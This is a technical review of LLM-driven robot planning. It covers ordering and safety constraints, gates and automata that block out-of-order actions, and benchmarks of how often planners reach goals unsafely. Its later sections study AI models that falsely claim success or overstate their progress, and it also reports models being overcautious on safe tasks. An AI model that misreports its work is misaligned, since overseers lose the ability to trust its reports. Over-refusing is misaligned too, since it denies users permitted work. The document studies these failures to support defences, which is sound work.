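The planner reached the goal unsafely in 23% of the ordinary tasks. About a sixth of its successes on simple tasks were unsafe, as were half of those on complex tasks, although it completed only eight complex tasks. The full GPT-4.1 was no safer. In its best configuration, it completed 60 of the 100 tasks, 19 of them unsafely.

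Safety guidelines in the prompt helped on a second set of 50 tasks. They told the robot to turn off whatever it had turned on, close whatever it had opened and put the knife back. When GPT-4.1 mini planned one step at a time with written reasoning, it reached the goal unsafely in 8 of the 50 tasks without the guidelines and in none with them. On the larger set, whose hazards are more varied, unsafe successes fell from 20 to 17 in the same comparison.

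These figures don't count order violations, because Sadhu and colleagues check the safety conditions only in the final state. A robot that reaches into the toaster while it is on and then switches it off would pass. The true number of unsafe successes could therefore be higher.

### Benchmarks from 2026

*SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores the timing of precautions. Each safety condition is tied to a risky action, and a program checks whether the condition holds just before that action, so a robot that takes a precaution but undoes it before the risky action fails.

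The 72 cases in which one object rests on another are the closest to pure ordering problems. If the robot moves the lower object first, the upper one may fall. Yang and colleagues attribute the safety failures in this group mainly to handling the objects in the wrong order. They compared these cases with similar tasks that lacked this kind of hazard.

| Model | Goal reached | Reached safely | Reached unsafely | Reached unsafely in comparison tasks |
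|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 49% | 30% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 44% | 26% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 40% | 29% | 4% |

The unsafe column only approximates the rate of order violations, because it includes runs that broke a condition on the final state and leaves out runs that moved the lower object too early and then failed the task. For hazards inside containers, the same three models reached the goal unsafely in 52% to 55% of cases. They also did so in 31% to 83% of the comparison tasks, so the container itself can't explain most of those failures.

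The prompt already included an instruction to put special emphasis on safety. Adding tips for the particular scenario, or asking the planner to turn each tip into an action, helped only some models and made some complete fewer tasks. A planner given a tip about falling objects must still work out which object to move first, whereas the exact conditions in IS-Bench left less of the order for it to work out.

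*SafetyALFRED* (2026) uses a simpler rule: if any of six household hazards is present, the agent must fix it before taking another step towards its goal. Compliance is easy to score, but the rule can be stricter than safety requires, since some hazards could wait until the agent gets near them.

Models that plan well can still produce dangerous plans. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) gave 23 models a goal and a description of the scene, without telling them which actions were dangerous. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of the tasks, but its plans were dangerous on 28.3%. That figure covers all kinds of danger, including ones unrelated to order, such as leaving a knife within a child's reach.

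The newest models seem to notice more hazards, but increasingly struggle to choose the right response. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a short sequence of images. They scored the type of response, the explanation of the risk and the proposed action separately. On the single-image tasks, GPT-6 Astra chose to proceed as normal in only 6.5% of the cases that needed a safeguard, a question or a refusal, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.6%. Both models were more often too cautious, holding back on 42% and 49% of the safe tasks, respectively.

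In the sequences where the robot could continue only with safeguards, GPT-6 Astra proposed the wrong handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had identified the risk and chosen the right type of response. Cui and colleagues don't score order, and the models only described their next action. In an example from *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot. It recognised the risk to a cat, but when it had to carry out the task, it closed a door and hit the cat.

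### Are the hazards contrived?

Some of these benchmarks test robots on staged hazards that may be rare in real use. Lu and colleagues put the oil bottle on the stove on purpose, and Zhan and colleagues also deliberately put hazards in the robot's way. Language models wrote the SafeMind tasks from a prompt that asked for high-risk, dangerous instructions, an image generator drew the scenes, and another language model judged the answers.

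The percentages therefore estimate how often a planner omits a needed precaution, not how often accidents happen. Estimating the risk in a home would also require knowing how often the hazard occurs and how often the omission causes harm. If one task in a thousand is hazardous and a robot skips the precaution in 30% of hazardous tasks, it would skip a needed precaution in about three of every 10,000 tasks.

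But many of the hazards are common. In most homes, toasters get left on and objects sit on top of other objects, and in VestaBench the planner was unsafe on ordinary requests. *Look Before You Jump In* bases its 91 scenes on housing and product safety standards and home-insurance surveys, which makes them harder to dismiss as invented. A household robot may also do dozens of tasks a day, so even a rare hazard will come up eventually.

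Much less evidence comes from real robots. Cui and colleagues generated their videos artificially because safety-critical events are rare in recorded robot data and dangerous to stage. That rarity is only weak reassurance about homes, where a robot may have no engineer standing by to stop it. Lima and colleagues' physical robot put a box down without checking for free space, though nothing broke. None of these benchmarks measures how often skipped precautions injure people or damage property in actual use.

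## Checking the plan and blocking out-of-order actions

A program outside the planner can block a step before the robot carries it out, which prevents an order violation instead of only recording it. The check can run while the planner writes its plan, on the finished plan, before each action, or after each action. Several of the systems below use an automaton, and the one for the cup is small enough to build by hand.

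### A four-state automaton for the cup

Here, a again means "the cup is on the tray" and b means "the cup is on the table". The requirement is (¬b U a) ∧ F b. We build its automaton by working out, after each step, what the rest of the run still has to achieve.

The automaton stays in the state *waiting*, with the whole requirement still to be met, until a or b becomes true. If a becomes true first, ¬b U a is permanently satisfied and only F b remains, so the automaton moves to *tray done*. Once b is also true, nothing remains, and the automaton moves to *finished*. If b becomes true in *waiting* while a is false, no later step can satisfy ¬b U a, and the automaton moves to *broken*. The table gives the next state for every case.

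| Current state | Cup on neither | On tray only | On table only | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | waiting | tray done | broken | finished |
| Tray done | tray done | tray done | finished | finished |
| Finished | finished | finished | finished | finished |
| Broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

A run satisfies the formula only if it ends in *finished*. A run that ends in *waiting* or *tray done* is incomplete but hasn't broken the order. If the cup must still be on the table when the robot stops, the *finished* row has to change so that the automaton goes back to *tray done* whenever b is false.

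The automaton has to read the starting state before the first action, as *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) specifies for its own system. If the cup starts on the table, the automaton therefore enters *broken* immediately. In the good run and the bad run below, the cup starts on the shelf.

| Good run | State | Bad run | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on shelf | waiting | Cup on shelf | waiting |
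| Pick up cup | waiting | Pick up cup | waiting |
| Place on tray | tray done | Place on table | broken |
| Pick up cup | tray done | Pick up cup | broken |
| Place on table | finished | Place on tray | broken |

The automaton described so far only checks what has already happened. A **gate**, a program that permits or blocks each action, must run before the action, so it has to predict which propositions would be true after it. Zaman and Neary use a standard rule: a proposition is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action doesn't make it false.

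Suppose the robot is holding the cup and the automaton is waiting. The gate blocks "Place the cup on the table" because it would make b true while a is still false, which would move the automaton to *broken*. It allows "Place the spoon on the table", which changes neither proposition. So the gate has to identify which object each command concerns. Pigey's DropAbove command names only the destination, so a gate for Pigey would also have to track what the gripper holds.

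In the bad run, the gate blocks the second action. The cup stays in the gripper, the automaton stays in *waiting*, and the planner gets a message such as "Refused: the cup has not been on the tray yet." The planner can then choose the tray. The message also gives a planner without a history the one fact about the past that it needs. The gate can also refuse "done" in *waiting* and *tray done*, with a message naming what is missing.

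### Restricting the planner while it writes

A language model writes a plan piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses an automaton to change those probabilities. In its example, a drone must not visit landmark A before landmark B. After the word "Goto", the model gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04, and it picks A. Going to A would put the automaton in a state from which it can't reach an accepting state, so the software sets A's probability to zero and rescales the rest, which raises B to 0.76 and D to 0.16. The model then picks again. For the cup, "table" would have a probability of zero until the plan included a visit to the tray.

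The tests used 500 drone tasks (visiting rooms in a building) and 500 tabletop tasks (moving blocks from racks into boxes), with one to five rules per task. One tabletop rule forbids moving the red block until the white block is in place. Most of the rules printed in the paper concern order, but some forbid combinations of rooms. The "rule broken" columns, calculated here from the published rates, cover plans that did everything asked but broke a rule.

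| Method | Drone: done within the rules | Drone: done, rule broken | Tabletop: done within the rules | Tabletop: done, rule broken | Planning time, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.6% | 40.6% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 2.2 s |
| Safety Chip (a gate, using GPT-4) | 84.4% | 7.4% | 73.2% | 13.0% | 28.1 s |
| Exhaustive search | 84.6% | 0% | 74.0% | 0% | 140.7 s |
| SELP without the restriction | 80.8% | 14.6% | 69.6% | 18.8% | 2.9 s |
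| SELP | 95.2% | 4.8% | 93.6% | 5.8% | 6.4 s |

GPT-4 completed the task while breaking a rule about as often as it completed the task without breaking one. It is an old model, and the tasks were hard. Their automata averaged about 350 states, compared with four for the cup. The exhaustive search never returned a plan that broke a rule, but it often reached its 300-second time limit.

SELP's planner was Llama 2 7B, a small model that Wu and colleagues had trained on tens of thousands of efficient plans. The last two rows show that the restriction added 14 points on the drone tasks and 24 on the tabletop tasks, on top of that training.

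The restriction guarantees only that the plan satisfies the formula, so a wrong formula still produces a wrong plan. To reduce such errors, SELP has a model paraphrase each command 20 times and writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. It then groups logically equivalent formulas and uses one from the largest group. This raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% on tabletop commands. The remaining mistranslations could account for many of SELP's rule violations.

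This method needs the model's probabilities, which companies that host models often don't provide in full. It also produces the whole plan before the robot moves, and Wu and colleagues didn't design a way to feed results back, so the plan doesn't change if a step fails.

An automaton can also restrict a conventional search-based planner. Zaman and Neary build it into the planning problem by adding a fact called Valid, which is true at the start and must be true at the goal. Any action that would break a rule deletes Valid, and no action can restore it, so the search abandons that branch. In their example, a robot arm must place a white block before it moves a red one. The planner moved the blocks in the wrong order without this rule, but found a correct plan once it was added.

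Adding each rule took about 30 to 80 milliseconds, but the planner then needed longer to prepare the enlarged problem. The more obvious approach, in which a rule makes the forbidden action unavailable, did much worse. It ran out of planning time with only a few rules in two of three test environments, and ran out of memory in the third.

### Checking the finished plan

If the planner produces a complete list of steps, a program can run it through the automaton and predict the state after each step. This takes almost no time, and the planner can rewrite a faulty list before the robot acts. Like SELP, though, the check can't allow for steps that fail. It is also harder to apply to a program whose branches depend on sensor readings.

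*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) instead uses a language model to review the list of actions. For each action, the model is given the task and the neighbouring actions, then decides whether to keep the action, move it, remove it or add a missing step. One example is a plan for making tea in which pouring the water comes before adding the tea. A formula catches that mistake only if someone has written a rule for it, whereas the reviewing model can rely on general knowledge.

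They tested the method on household plans written by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

| Reviewer | Order errors per plan |
|---|---|
| No review | 16.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, asked to reason step by step | 16.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, with VerifyLLM | 15.12 |
| Claude, with VerifyLLM | 9.47 |
| Claude, with VerifyLLM but no LTL formula | 9.80 |

When the small model reviewed its own plans, order errors fell by only 8%, and with a simpler prompt they rose slightly. When the stronger model did the review, they fell by 43%. These results support having a stronger model review the plan, but give little support for having a weak model check its own.

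Grigorev and colleagues count an "order error" at every position where a plan differs from a reference plan, which is not the same as counting order violations. If a plan omits the first of six steps and lists the other five in the correct order, it gets five order errors because all five are in the wrong position. A plan that lists independent steps in a different but harmless order also gets errors.

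The LTL formula made little difference, perhaps because it carried little information about order. For "heat water, add tea, serve", the paper's example formula requires each action to happen eventually, in any order. The prompt also includes only the formula's propositions, so even a correct "until" would be dropped before the review. The model reviews each action with only a few steps on either side, so it can miss a conflict between steps that are far apart.

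### Refusing an action before it runs

A gate between the planner and the skills works with every planning method, because a step-by-step planner, a fixed list and a program all have to call the same skills. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example for language models, called Safety Chip. A person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. An automaton built from the formulas then tests each action the planner proposes. If an action would break a rule, Safety Chip blocks it, and a language model explains the violation to the planner, which tries again.

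In one example, the robot has to go to the toilet, but it must enter the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. The planner first proposes the bathroom, then the living room, and the gate rejects both. On the third attempt, it goes to the bedroom and completes the route from there. In another example, the planner puts a book on a shelf and reports that the task is done, but the gate rejects the report because the rules require further errands once the book is there.

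One experiment used only ordering rules, such as "Don't go to kitchen before bathroom", making it one of the few to measure order violations directly. Another used more varied household rules. GPT-4 was the planner in all the experiments.

| Method | Room order: goal reached | Room order: rules kept | Household rules: goal reached | Household rules: rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner not told the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
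| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Gate, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Gate, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

With the ordering rules in its prompt, GPT-4 reached the goal in every run but broke the order in 44% of them. A check of only the final state would have passed every run. Newer models would probably do better, but a perfect success rate can still reveal little about order. The first row provides a baseline, where the planner followed the rules 38% of the time without having them in its prompt.

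In the room-order test, wrong formulas caused the gate with unchecked formulas to let some violations through. They also caused it to block actions that the robot needed, so the robot reached the goal less often than with no gate.

Yang, Raman and colleagues then ran two tasks on a Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, with up to ten rules for each. With the gate, the robot followed every rule in all runs, compared with 34% of runs when the rules were in the prompt and 55% with Code as Policies. The researchers assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures, so the tests covered planning but not the robot's perception or grip. In three further tests where the rules contradicted the task, the gate stopped the robot safely, while under the other two methods it continued and broke the rules.

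### Ordering rules for tool calls

Software agents need similar gates. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, which applies rules to an agent's tool calls. A typical rule requires a customer service agent to identify the customer before opening an order. Agent-C uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Before each call, the solver tests whether the calls so far plus the new one could still satisfy the rules. If not, the model has to produce another call.

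The rules can compare the details of two calls. In the example, the customer the agent identified must own the order. For the robot, a single rule could require that any cup going to the table has already been on the tray. The LTL formulas for the same task need separate propositions for each cup.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The rules cover more than the order of actions, such as where a refund may go.

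| Model | Retail: rules kept | Retail: task done within the rules | Airline: rules kept | Airline: task done within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93% | 77% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-5 alone | 92% | 71% | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 43% |

The gate removed every violation without making the agents less useful, but both agents still failed more than half of the airline tasks. With another model, Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average task time from 333 to 480 seconds.

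The retry method also affects how many tokens (pieces of text) are discarded. With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the faulty call and continue from there, but with a hosted model it has to resend the whole prompt. In a test with one small model on the retail tasks, resending the prompt discarded about 257 tokens each time the agent called the model, compared with 18 for going back. If the model produces no acceptable call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error that the model can read at the next step.

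### Adding the missing step

Refusing an out-of-order action leaves the language model to find the missing step. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes SCLPlan, a system that tries to supply that step. An engineer writes down what must be true before each action and what the action changes. When the language model proposes an action whose preconditions don't hold, the software looks for actions that would make them hold and runs those first. A conventional planner also searches for a complete solution at every step and takes over if it finds one.

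On a Spot robot, SCLPlan completed all ten tasks, one run each.

| Method | Tasks completed out of 10 |
|---|---|
| SCLPlan | 10 |
| Language model with the precondition check | 7 |
| Language model alone | 5 |
| Conventional planner alone | 3 |

Ten runs per method are too few for a precise comparison. The language model alone completed three tasks that the version with the precondition check failed, so chance or some other fault affected the results. Stronger evidence comes from 134 simulated household tasks, where GPT-4o succeeded on 62% alone, 97% with the check, and 99% with the complete system. With the check in place, about 23% of the actions GPT-4o proposed were invalid, and the software corrected 70% of those.

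These results measure task success, mostly for steps whose order is physically forced. But an engineer could make the same system enforce the user's order by adding a fact, "the cup has been on the tray". Placing the cup on the tray would make this fact true, and placing it on the table would require it. If the model proposed placing the cup on the table too early, the software could insert the tray step automatically.

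### Checking what the action actually did

Suppose the robot tries to put a cup on a tray that sits on a counter, but misses, and the cup lands on the counter. If the gate records the result it predicted, the automaton moves to *tray done* and the gate will let the robot take the cup to the table. The automaton stays in *waiting*, and the gate keeps blocking that move, if the gate checks the robot's observation of the scene first. The gate should therefore use predictions only to judge proposed actions, and the automaton should change state only on what the robot observes afterwards.

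Neither the end of a skill nor the planner's report is enough evidence that a step succeeded. Quartey notes that a skill may also stop because it ran out of time or failed. In an example from *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a language model responding to a computer security incident can propose an action and attach a note, but the monitor never receives the note. Ordinary software supplies the facts that the monitor relies on, such as whether an approval is valid. Likewise, a camera or a weight sensor should confirm that the cup is on the tray, rather than the planner's summary.

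*SafeMind*'s action check finishes before the robot starts, so it can't do this. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that tests an action's conditions beforehand, then tests the updated scene against conditions that must always hold. After any violation, the monitor stops the robot and rejects every later action, so the planner can't override it.

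A permanent stop makes sense if the robot might hit someone, but it is a poor response if the robot has just turned on a burner, because the monitor would also block the robot from turning it off. Each rule therefore needs its own response, and for some rules the safest one is to permit only a short list of recovery actions.

A check after the action can also come too late. If the tray is on the table and the cup slides off it onto the table before coming to rest, the order is broken even though the command was correct. The gate would not have blocked that command, and the later check can only detect the violation after it has happened. A monitor that checks only between actions could also miss a robot briefly resting the cup on the table during a single skill.

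### What the guarantee covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the sequence of calls so far satisfies the rules, it will still satisfy them after any further call that Agent-C allows. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the state of the tools during the run. A company can largely ensure this for a database, but in a kitchen a person can pick up the cup while the robot is turning round.

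The robot's sequence of actions is guaranteed to meet the formula, provided that the formula says what the user meant and the robot's labels for the world are right. Quartey divides the second condition in two, requiring that the symbols refer to the right objects and that the model of what each action does be correct. The cup task can fail if either the formula or the labels are wrong.

If someone writes F(a ∧ F b), the formula accepts a run that starts with the table and then repairs the order. Its automaton has no *broken* state, so the gate never blocks a physical action and can only reject "done" until the robot has redone the steps. A builder can catch this error early by checking that the automaton has a broken state and that the bad run leads to it.

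Suppose the formula is right, but the camera software labels a dinner plate as the tray. When the robot puts the cup on the plate, a becomes true, and the gate lets the cup go to the table. Every check passes, and the log shows no error. The camera can also miss a correct action. If the robot's arm blocks the view of the tray, a stays false, and the gate blocks the move to the table even though the robot did everything right.

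A gate therefore needs reliable labels as well as reliable formulas. ViTL's automaton did better than the planner, but that experiment used perfect labels.

A gate also can't ensure that the robot finishes the task. If the tray is in the dishwasher, the automaton still has a path through *tray done*, but the robot can't complete that step. The planner will keep trying the table step, and the gate will correctly block it every time. A builder needs to limit the number of attempts and decide what the robot does next, such as putting the cup back on the shelf and asking the user.

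### Choosing where to check

| Place of the check | What it needs | Delay | At a dead end | Freedom to replan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the planner writes | The model's probabilities | 6.4 s per plan in SELP, 2.9 s without the restriction | Detects one in the rules but not in the room | None until the planner writes a new plan |
| Finished list, automaton | A model of what each action does | Very small | Detects one in the rules before the robot moves | The planner can rewrite the whole list |
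| Finished list, language model | A capable reviewing model | At least one model call per step | May miss it | The reviewer can change anything, including correct steps |
| Before each action | The current state and a model of each action | 44% longer per task in one Agent-C test | The robot may already be holding something | Any next step that the rules allow |
| After each action | Reliable sensing | One observation per action | Reveals that a step failed | Depends on whether the monitor stops the robot |

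When order matters, the best approach is usually a gate that checks each action before it runs and updates its automaton from observations. The gate also protects against a repair that drops the requirement, because the formula is kept outside the planner, but only if the planner can't edit the formula. In Dai and colleagues' two-truck case, the model could revise its own constraints after a failure, so a gate built from those constraints would have changed along with the plan.

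If there is a complete list of steps, checking it before the robot starts is worth the small extra effort. The gate would catch the same mistake later, but by then the robot might be at the table holding a full cup with nowhere to put it.

Asking the planner to recheck its own plan is enough when a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, or when the order only saves time. If the robot sets out the forks before the napkins, someone can swap them. Rechecking is also useful for common-sense steps that nobody has written as rules, and ideally a stronger model than the one that made the plan does it. But a recheck shouldn't be the only protection when one violation does lasting harm, such as placing a hot pan on a wooden table before the mat is there.

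## What a robot's report of success is worth

A gate can stop a robot from breaking the required order, but many robots run without one. In that case, the user's first evidence of success is usually the planner's own claim that it finished the task. An **overclaim** is a claim of success on a run that an independent check scores as failed. That check is often a **verifier**, a program outside the planner that scores the run from the true state of the world or from the log.

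The report of success comes from the same model that chose the steps, often based on the same mistaken record of what has happened, so it will probably repeat the mistake. A final camera check won't reveal that the robot skipped the tray, though it can reveal a dropped cup on the floor.

How much a claim is worth depends on how often the planner also makes it after a failure. Let s be the share of runs that succeed, c the share of successful runs that end with a claim of success, and o the share of failed runs that end with one. The share of success claims that are true is then:

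s·c / (s·c + (1 − s)·o)

If the planner claims success after every run, c and o are both 1 and the result is just s, so the claim adds nothing to what the user knew. In Safety Chip's room-order test, such a claim would have been wrong in 44% of GPT-4's runs, even with the rules in its prompt.

Benchmarks measure o mostly on failures that are still visible at the end of the task. o is probably higher for order violations, since they leave less evidence for the planner to detect.

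### Reaching the goal and reporting it

VIGIL scores what the robot did separately from what the model reported. Chen and colleagues ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes in simulated homes. The episodes were in eight equal groups, ranging from clicking on a visible object to opening a container and moving what was inside. At each step the model got one first-person camera image and no message about whether its last action had worked. The prompt included an instruction not to report success just because the scene looked right.

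A program scored each episode in two ways. W counts the episodes whose goal state held at the end, and B counts only those that also ended with a correct report. The last column gives each model's more common reporting fault, as a share of all its episodes.

| Model | Goal state reached (W) | Reached and correctly reported (B) | Main reporting fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | False report, 24.6% |
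| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | False report, 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report, 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | False report, 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | False report, 69.9% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each completed about 40% of the tasks, but their scores were almost 20 points apart once a correct report was required. InternVL's main problem was failing to stop. In 201 of the 399 episodes where it reached the goal, it kept going until its steps ran out, mostly by driving around. This wastes time, and on an ordered task a robot that keeps acting could undo its own work, but it doesn't mislead anyone, because the model makes no report.

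False reports are worse for a user who relies on the claim, and the gap between W and B can hide them because it covers only episodes that reached the goal. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the goal in just a quarter of its episodes. It ended 69.9% of them with a false report, more than three times as many as it completed and reported correctly, yet its gap of only four points makes it look reliable.

For the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the robot had made no progress. It had not moved closer to its target or changed anything the task mentioned. The model may have misjudged the scene or used the report to end the episode, and the data fit both explanations.

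Telling models when an action had failed helped some much more than others. Chen and colleagues added two signals, one for a target out of reach and one for a blocked path. Gemini 3.1 Pro's B score rose by 13 points and its rate of false reports fell by 9 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but the share of episodes in which it ran out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5 points, and its B score rose by less than one point. GPT-5.4 still made false reports in about half of its episodes.

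Some models struggled to report even an object's current state. In one group of episodes, the model only had to look at an object and report whether it was on or off, or open or closed. GPT-5.4 had the object in view at the end of 92.8% of these episodes but reported its state correctly in only 72.0%. Answer format can explain part of such a gap. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model trained for robots, scored zero on this group because it answered only "success" or "fail". A question about order is harder still because it concerns the past, and the current image may not contain the answer.

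VIGIL doesn't check whether a model's claims about the order of its steps are true. In its 125 sequential tasks, such as opening a container, picking up an object and placing it somewhere else, the program checks only whether the robot holds the object or the object is in the right place. A model that did the steps in a forbidden order and reported success would still get full marks if the object ended up where it belonged. The models in the table are also no longer the newest.

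### What claims from stronger planners are worth

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger planners and gives them more information. The models controlled a simulated two-armed robot through direct commands or short programs. They received camera images, the positions of the arms and signals for whether the fingers were touching anything. The study tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that passes messages between the model and the robot. Each combination had three attempts at each of 25 tasks, for a total of 675 attempts.

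The model ends an attempt by calling "done" with a written report and a yes-or-no claim of success. A hidden verifier then scores the attempt but never shows the model the result. The table covers the three strongest combinations, and its last row is calculated from the published counts.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
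| Attempts that succeeded | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Failed attempts with an overclaim | 15.0% | 34.2% | 26.8% |
| Failed attempts with no claim | 15.0% | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| Successful attempts with a claim of failure (underclaim) | 1.8% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Successful attempts with no claim | 0% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| Success claims that were true | 54 of 57 (95%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |

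An attempt is more likely to have succeeded if the model reports success. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73% of all its attempts and in 95% of those it reported as successes. For Claude Opus 5, the overall success rate was 49% or 45%, depending on the harness, and the rate among reported successes was 73%, so about one in four of its success reports was false.

Among failed attempts that ended with a claim, Opus's claim was false in 13 of 27 cases with the reference harness and 11 of 23 with Claude Code, or 48% for both. The figure for Astra is 3 of 17. Opus's overall overclaim rate is lower with Claude Code because more of its failed attempts hit a limit on tool calls or simulated time before the model could report anything. A robot that often gets cut off can therefore have a low overclaim rate without being more reliable, so missing claims need their own row in the table.

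Astra's rate is based on only 20 failures. Three overclaims in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, and several of the attempts were at the same task.

The weaker combinations mostly ran out of calls or time. Across all nine combinations, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended with no claim, and 74 of the other 146 ended with a false claim of success. Claims of failure were far more trustworthy, as 72 of the 74 made were correct. A user can reasonably believe a report of failure but should check a report of success.

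The verifier scores 21 of the 25 tasks on the final state. The other four require an event at some point, such as ringing a bell or pouring balls into a bin. Several instructions include steps that a final-state score may not cover. In one, the robot must pick up a red block with its left arm, hand it to its right arm and place it on a blue pad, but the only subgoal Lyu and colleagues list is the block's position on the pad. In another, the left arm must set a mug down in the middle of the table before the right arm hangs it on a rack, but the only listed subgoal is the mug's position on the rack.

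A robot that skipped the handover would therefore probably pass, and its claim of success would count as correct. The block example is then like that of the cup that never went to the tray. The overclaim rates in the table leave out any claim that is false only about the intermediate steps.

### Mistakes that build up during a run

A single claim at the end of a run doesn't show when the planner went wrong. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked for reports throughout each run. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each attempted 100 tasks in simulated homes and offices, for a total of 800 runs.

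Before each action, the model had to list the requirements already met and classify its last action as progress, no change or a step backwards. It also predicted which requirements it would have met by the end. After the run, it judged which ones it had met. It gave a confidence for every answer, and a program compared the answers with the true state of the simulation. In about half the runs, the software also introduced faults without an error message, such as a door failing to close or an object falling from the robot's hand.

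In the last third of a run, the models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. They were more accurate early on, perhaps because the right answer was that nothing was finished yet. Later they had to work out which results they had achieved and which of those still held. They still overestimated the result when they looked back afterwards, which is when a planner claims to have completed the task.

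In one example, the task was to close the room door and then sit down. The robot sat down with the door open, and the model reported progress with 99% confidence, giving as its reason that the robot was now sitting and the door was still open. A better camera would not have changed this report, because the stated reason already included the fact that made sitting down premature. If the robot had then stood up, closed the door and sat down again, the final state would have been right, and only a record of the run would have shown the mistake.

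In other cases the model misread the scene in a way that fit its plan. In one run, a robot was supposed to eat some bread, but the software made it drop the bread. The model inferred from the empty hand that the robot had finished eating, even though the bread was visible on the floor and the robot's hunger reading had not changed.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol sort the false reports of progress by cause. For GPT-6.1 Terra, 53.6% of them were like the door example, where the robot acted on something relevant but a condition was still unmet. This group also includes robots that stopped too far from their target, so the figure doesn't measure order errors alone. For two other models, about 70% of the false reports came from acting on the wrong object. One model ate an eggplant and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress on eating bread.

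A false report of progress can also distort the predictions that follow. When a model falsely reported progress and changed its forecast at the same time, its predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 points, while its forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points. A planner that counts an early step as progress may therefore carry the error into its final claim. The 35 composite tasks in the test include ordering constraints, but the published results don't separate order errors from other mistakes.

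### What a stated confidence is good for

A planner can attach a percentage to its claim, as these models did. There are two ways to judge such percentages. **Calibration error** measures how far they are from the actual share of correct reports. Yang and colleagues sort the reports into ten bins by confidence and calculate:

ECE = Σ_b p_b · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

In the expected calibration error (ECE), p_b is the share of reports in bin b (weighted so that long runs don't dominate), acc(b) is the share of those reports that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. If every report has a confidence of 95% and 70% of them are correct, the calibration error is 25 percentage points.

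**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct report has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a score of 100% means every correct report has higher confidence than every incorrect one.

The first three columns of figures cover the judgments the models made after the run, and the last covers their judgments of single actions.

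| Model | Calibration error | After recalibration | AUROC, whole run | AUROC, last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 13.7 | 11.1 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.0 | 12.0 | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.0 | 9.2 | 81% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 84% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13.0 | 8.6 | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.1 | 9.6 | 69% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.4 | 13.9 | 82% | 66% |
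| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 22.1 | 12.5 | 74% | 61% |

The models were generally overconfident, but most of them gave their correct reports higher confidence than their false ones. Recalibration can correct much of the overconfidence by replacing each confidence q with σ(a · logit(q) + b), where logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)) and σ is its inverse. Software fits a and b to runs with known results, and a can't be negative.

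This formula can stretch, shrink or shift the percentages, but it never ranks a less confident report above a more confident one, so it can't improve how well a planner tells its good reports from its bad ones. In an extreme case, recalibrating Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments of single actions cut the error from 20.4 points to 0.03 by moving every report into one narrow range around the average accuracy. The percentages were then almost exactly right on average but useless for choosing which reports to check.

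A planner's confidence is best used to decide which runs to check first. If a person has time to watch only 20 of 100 recordings, starting with the least confident claims of success should turn up more failures than picking at random. Low confidence can also prompt the robot to look again.

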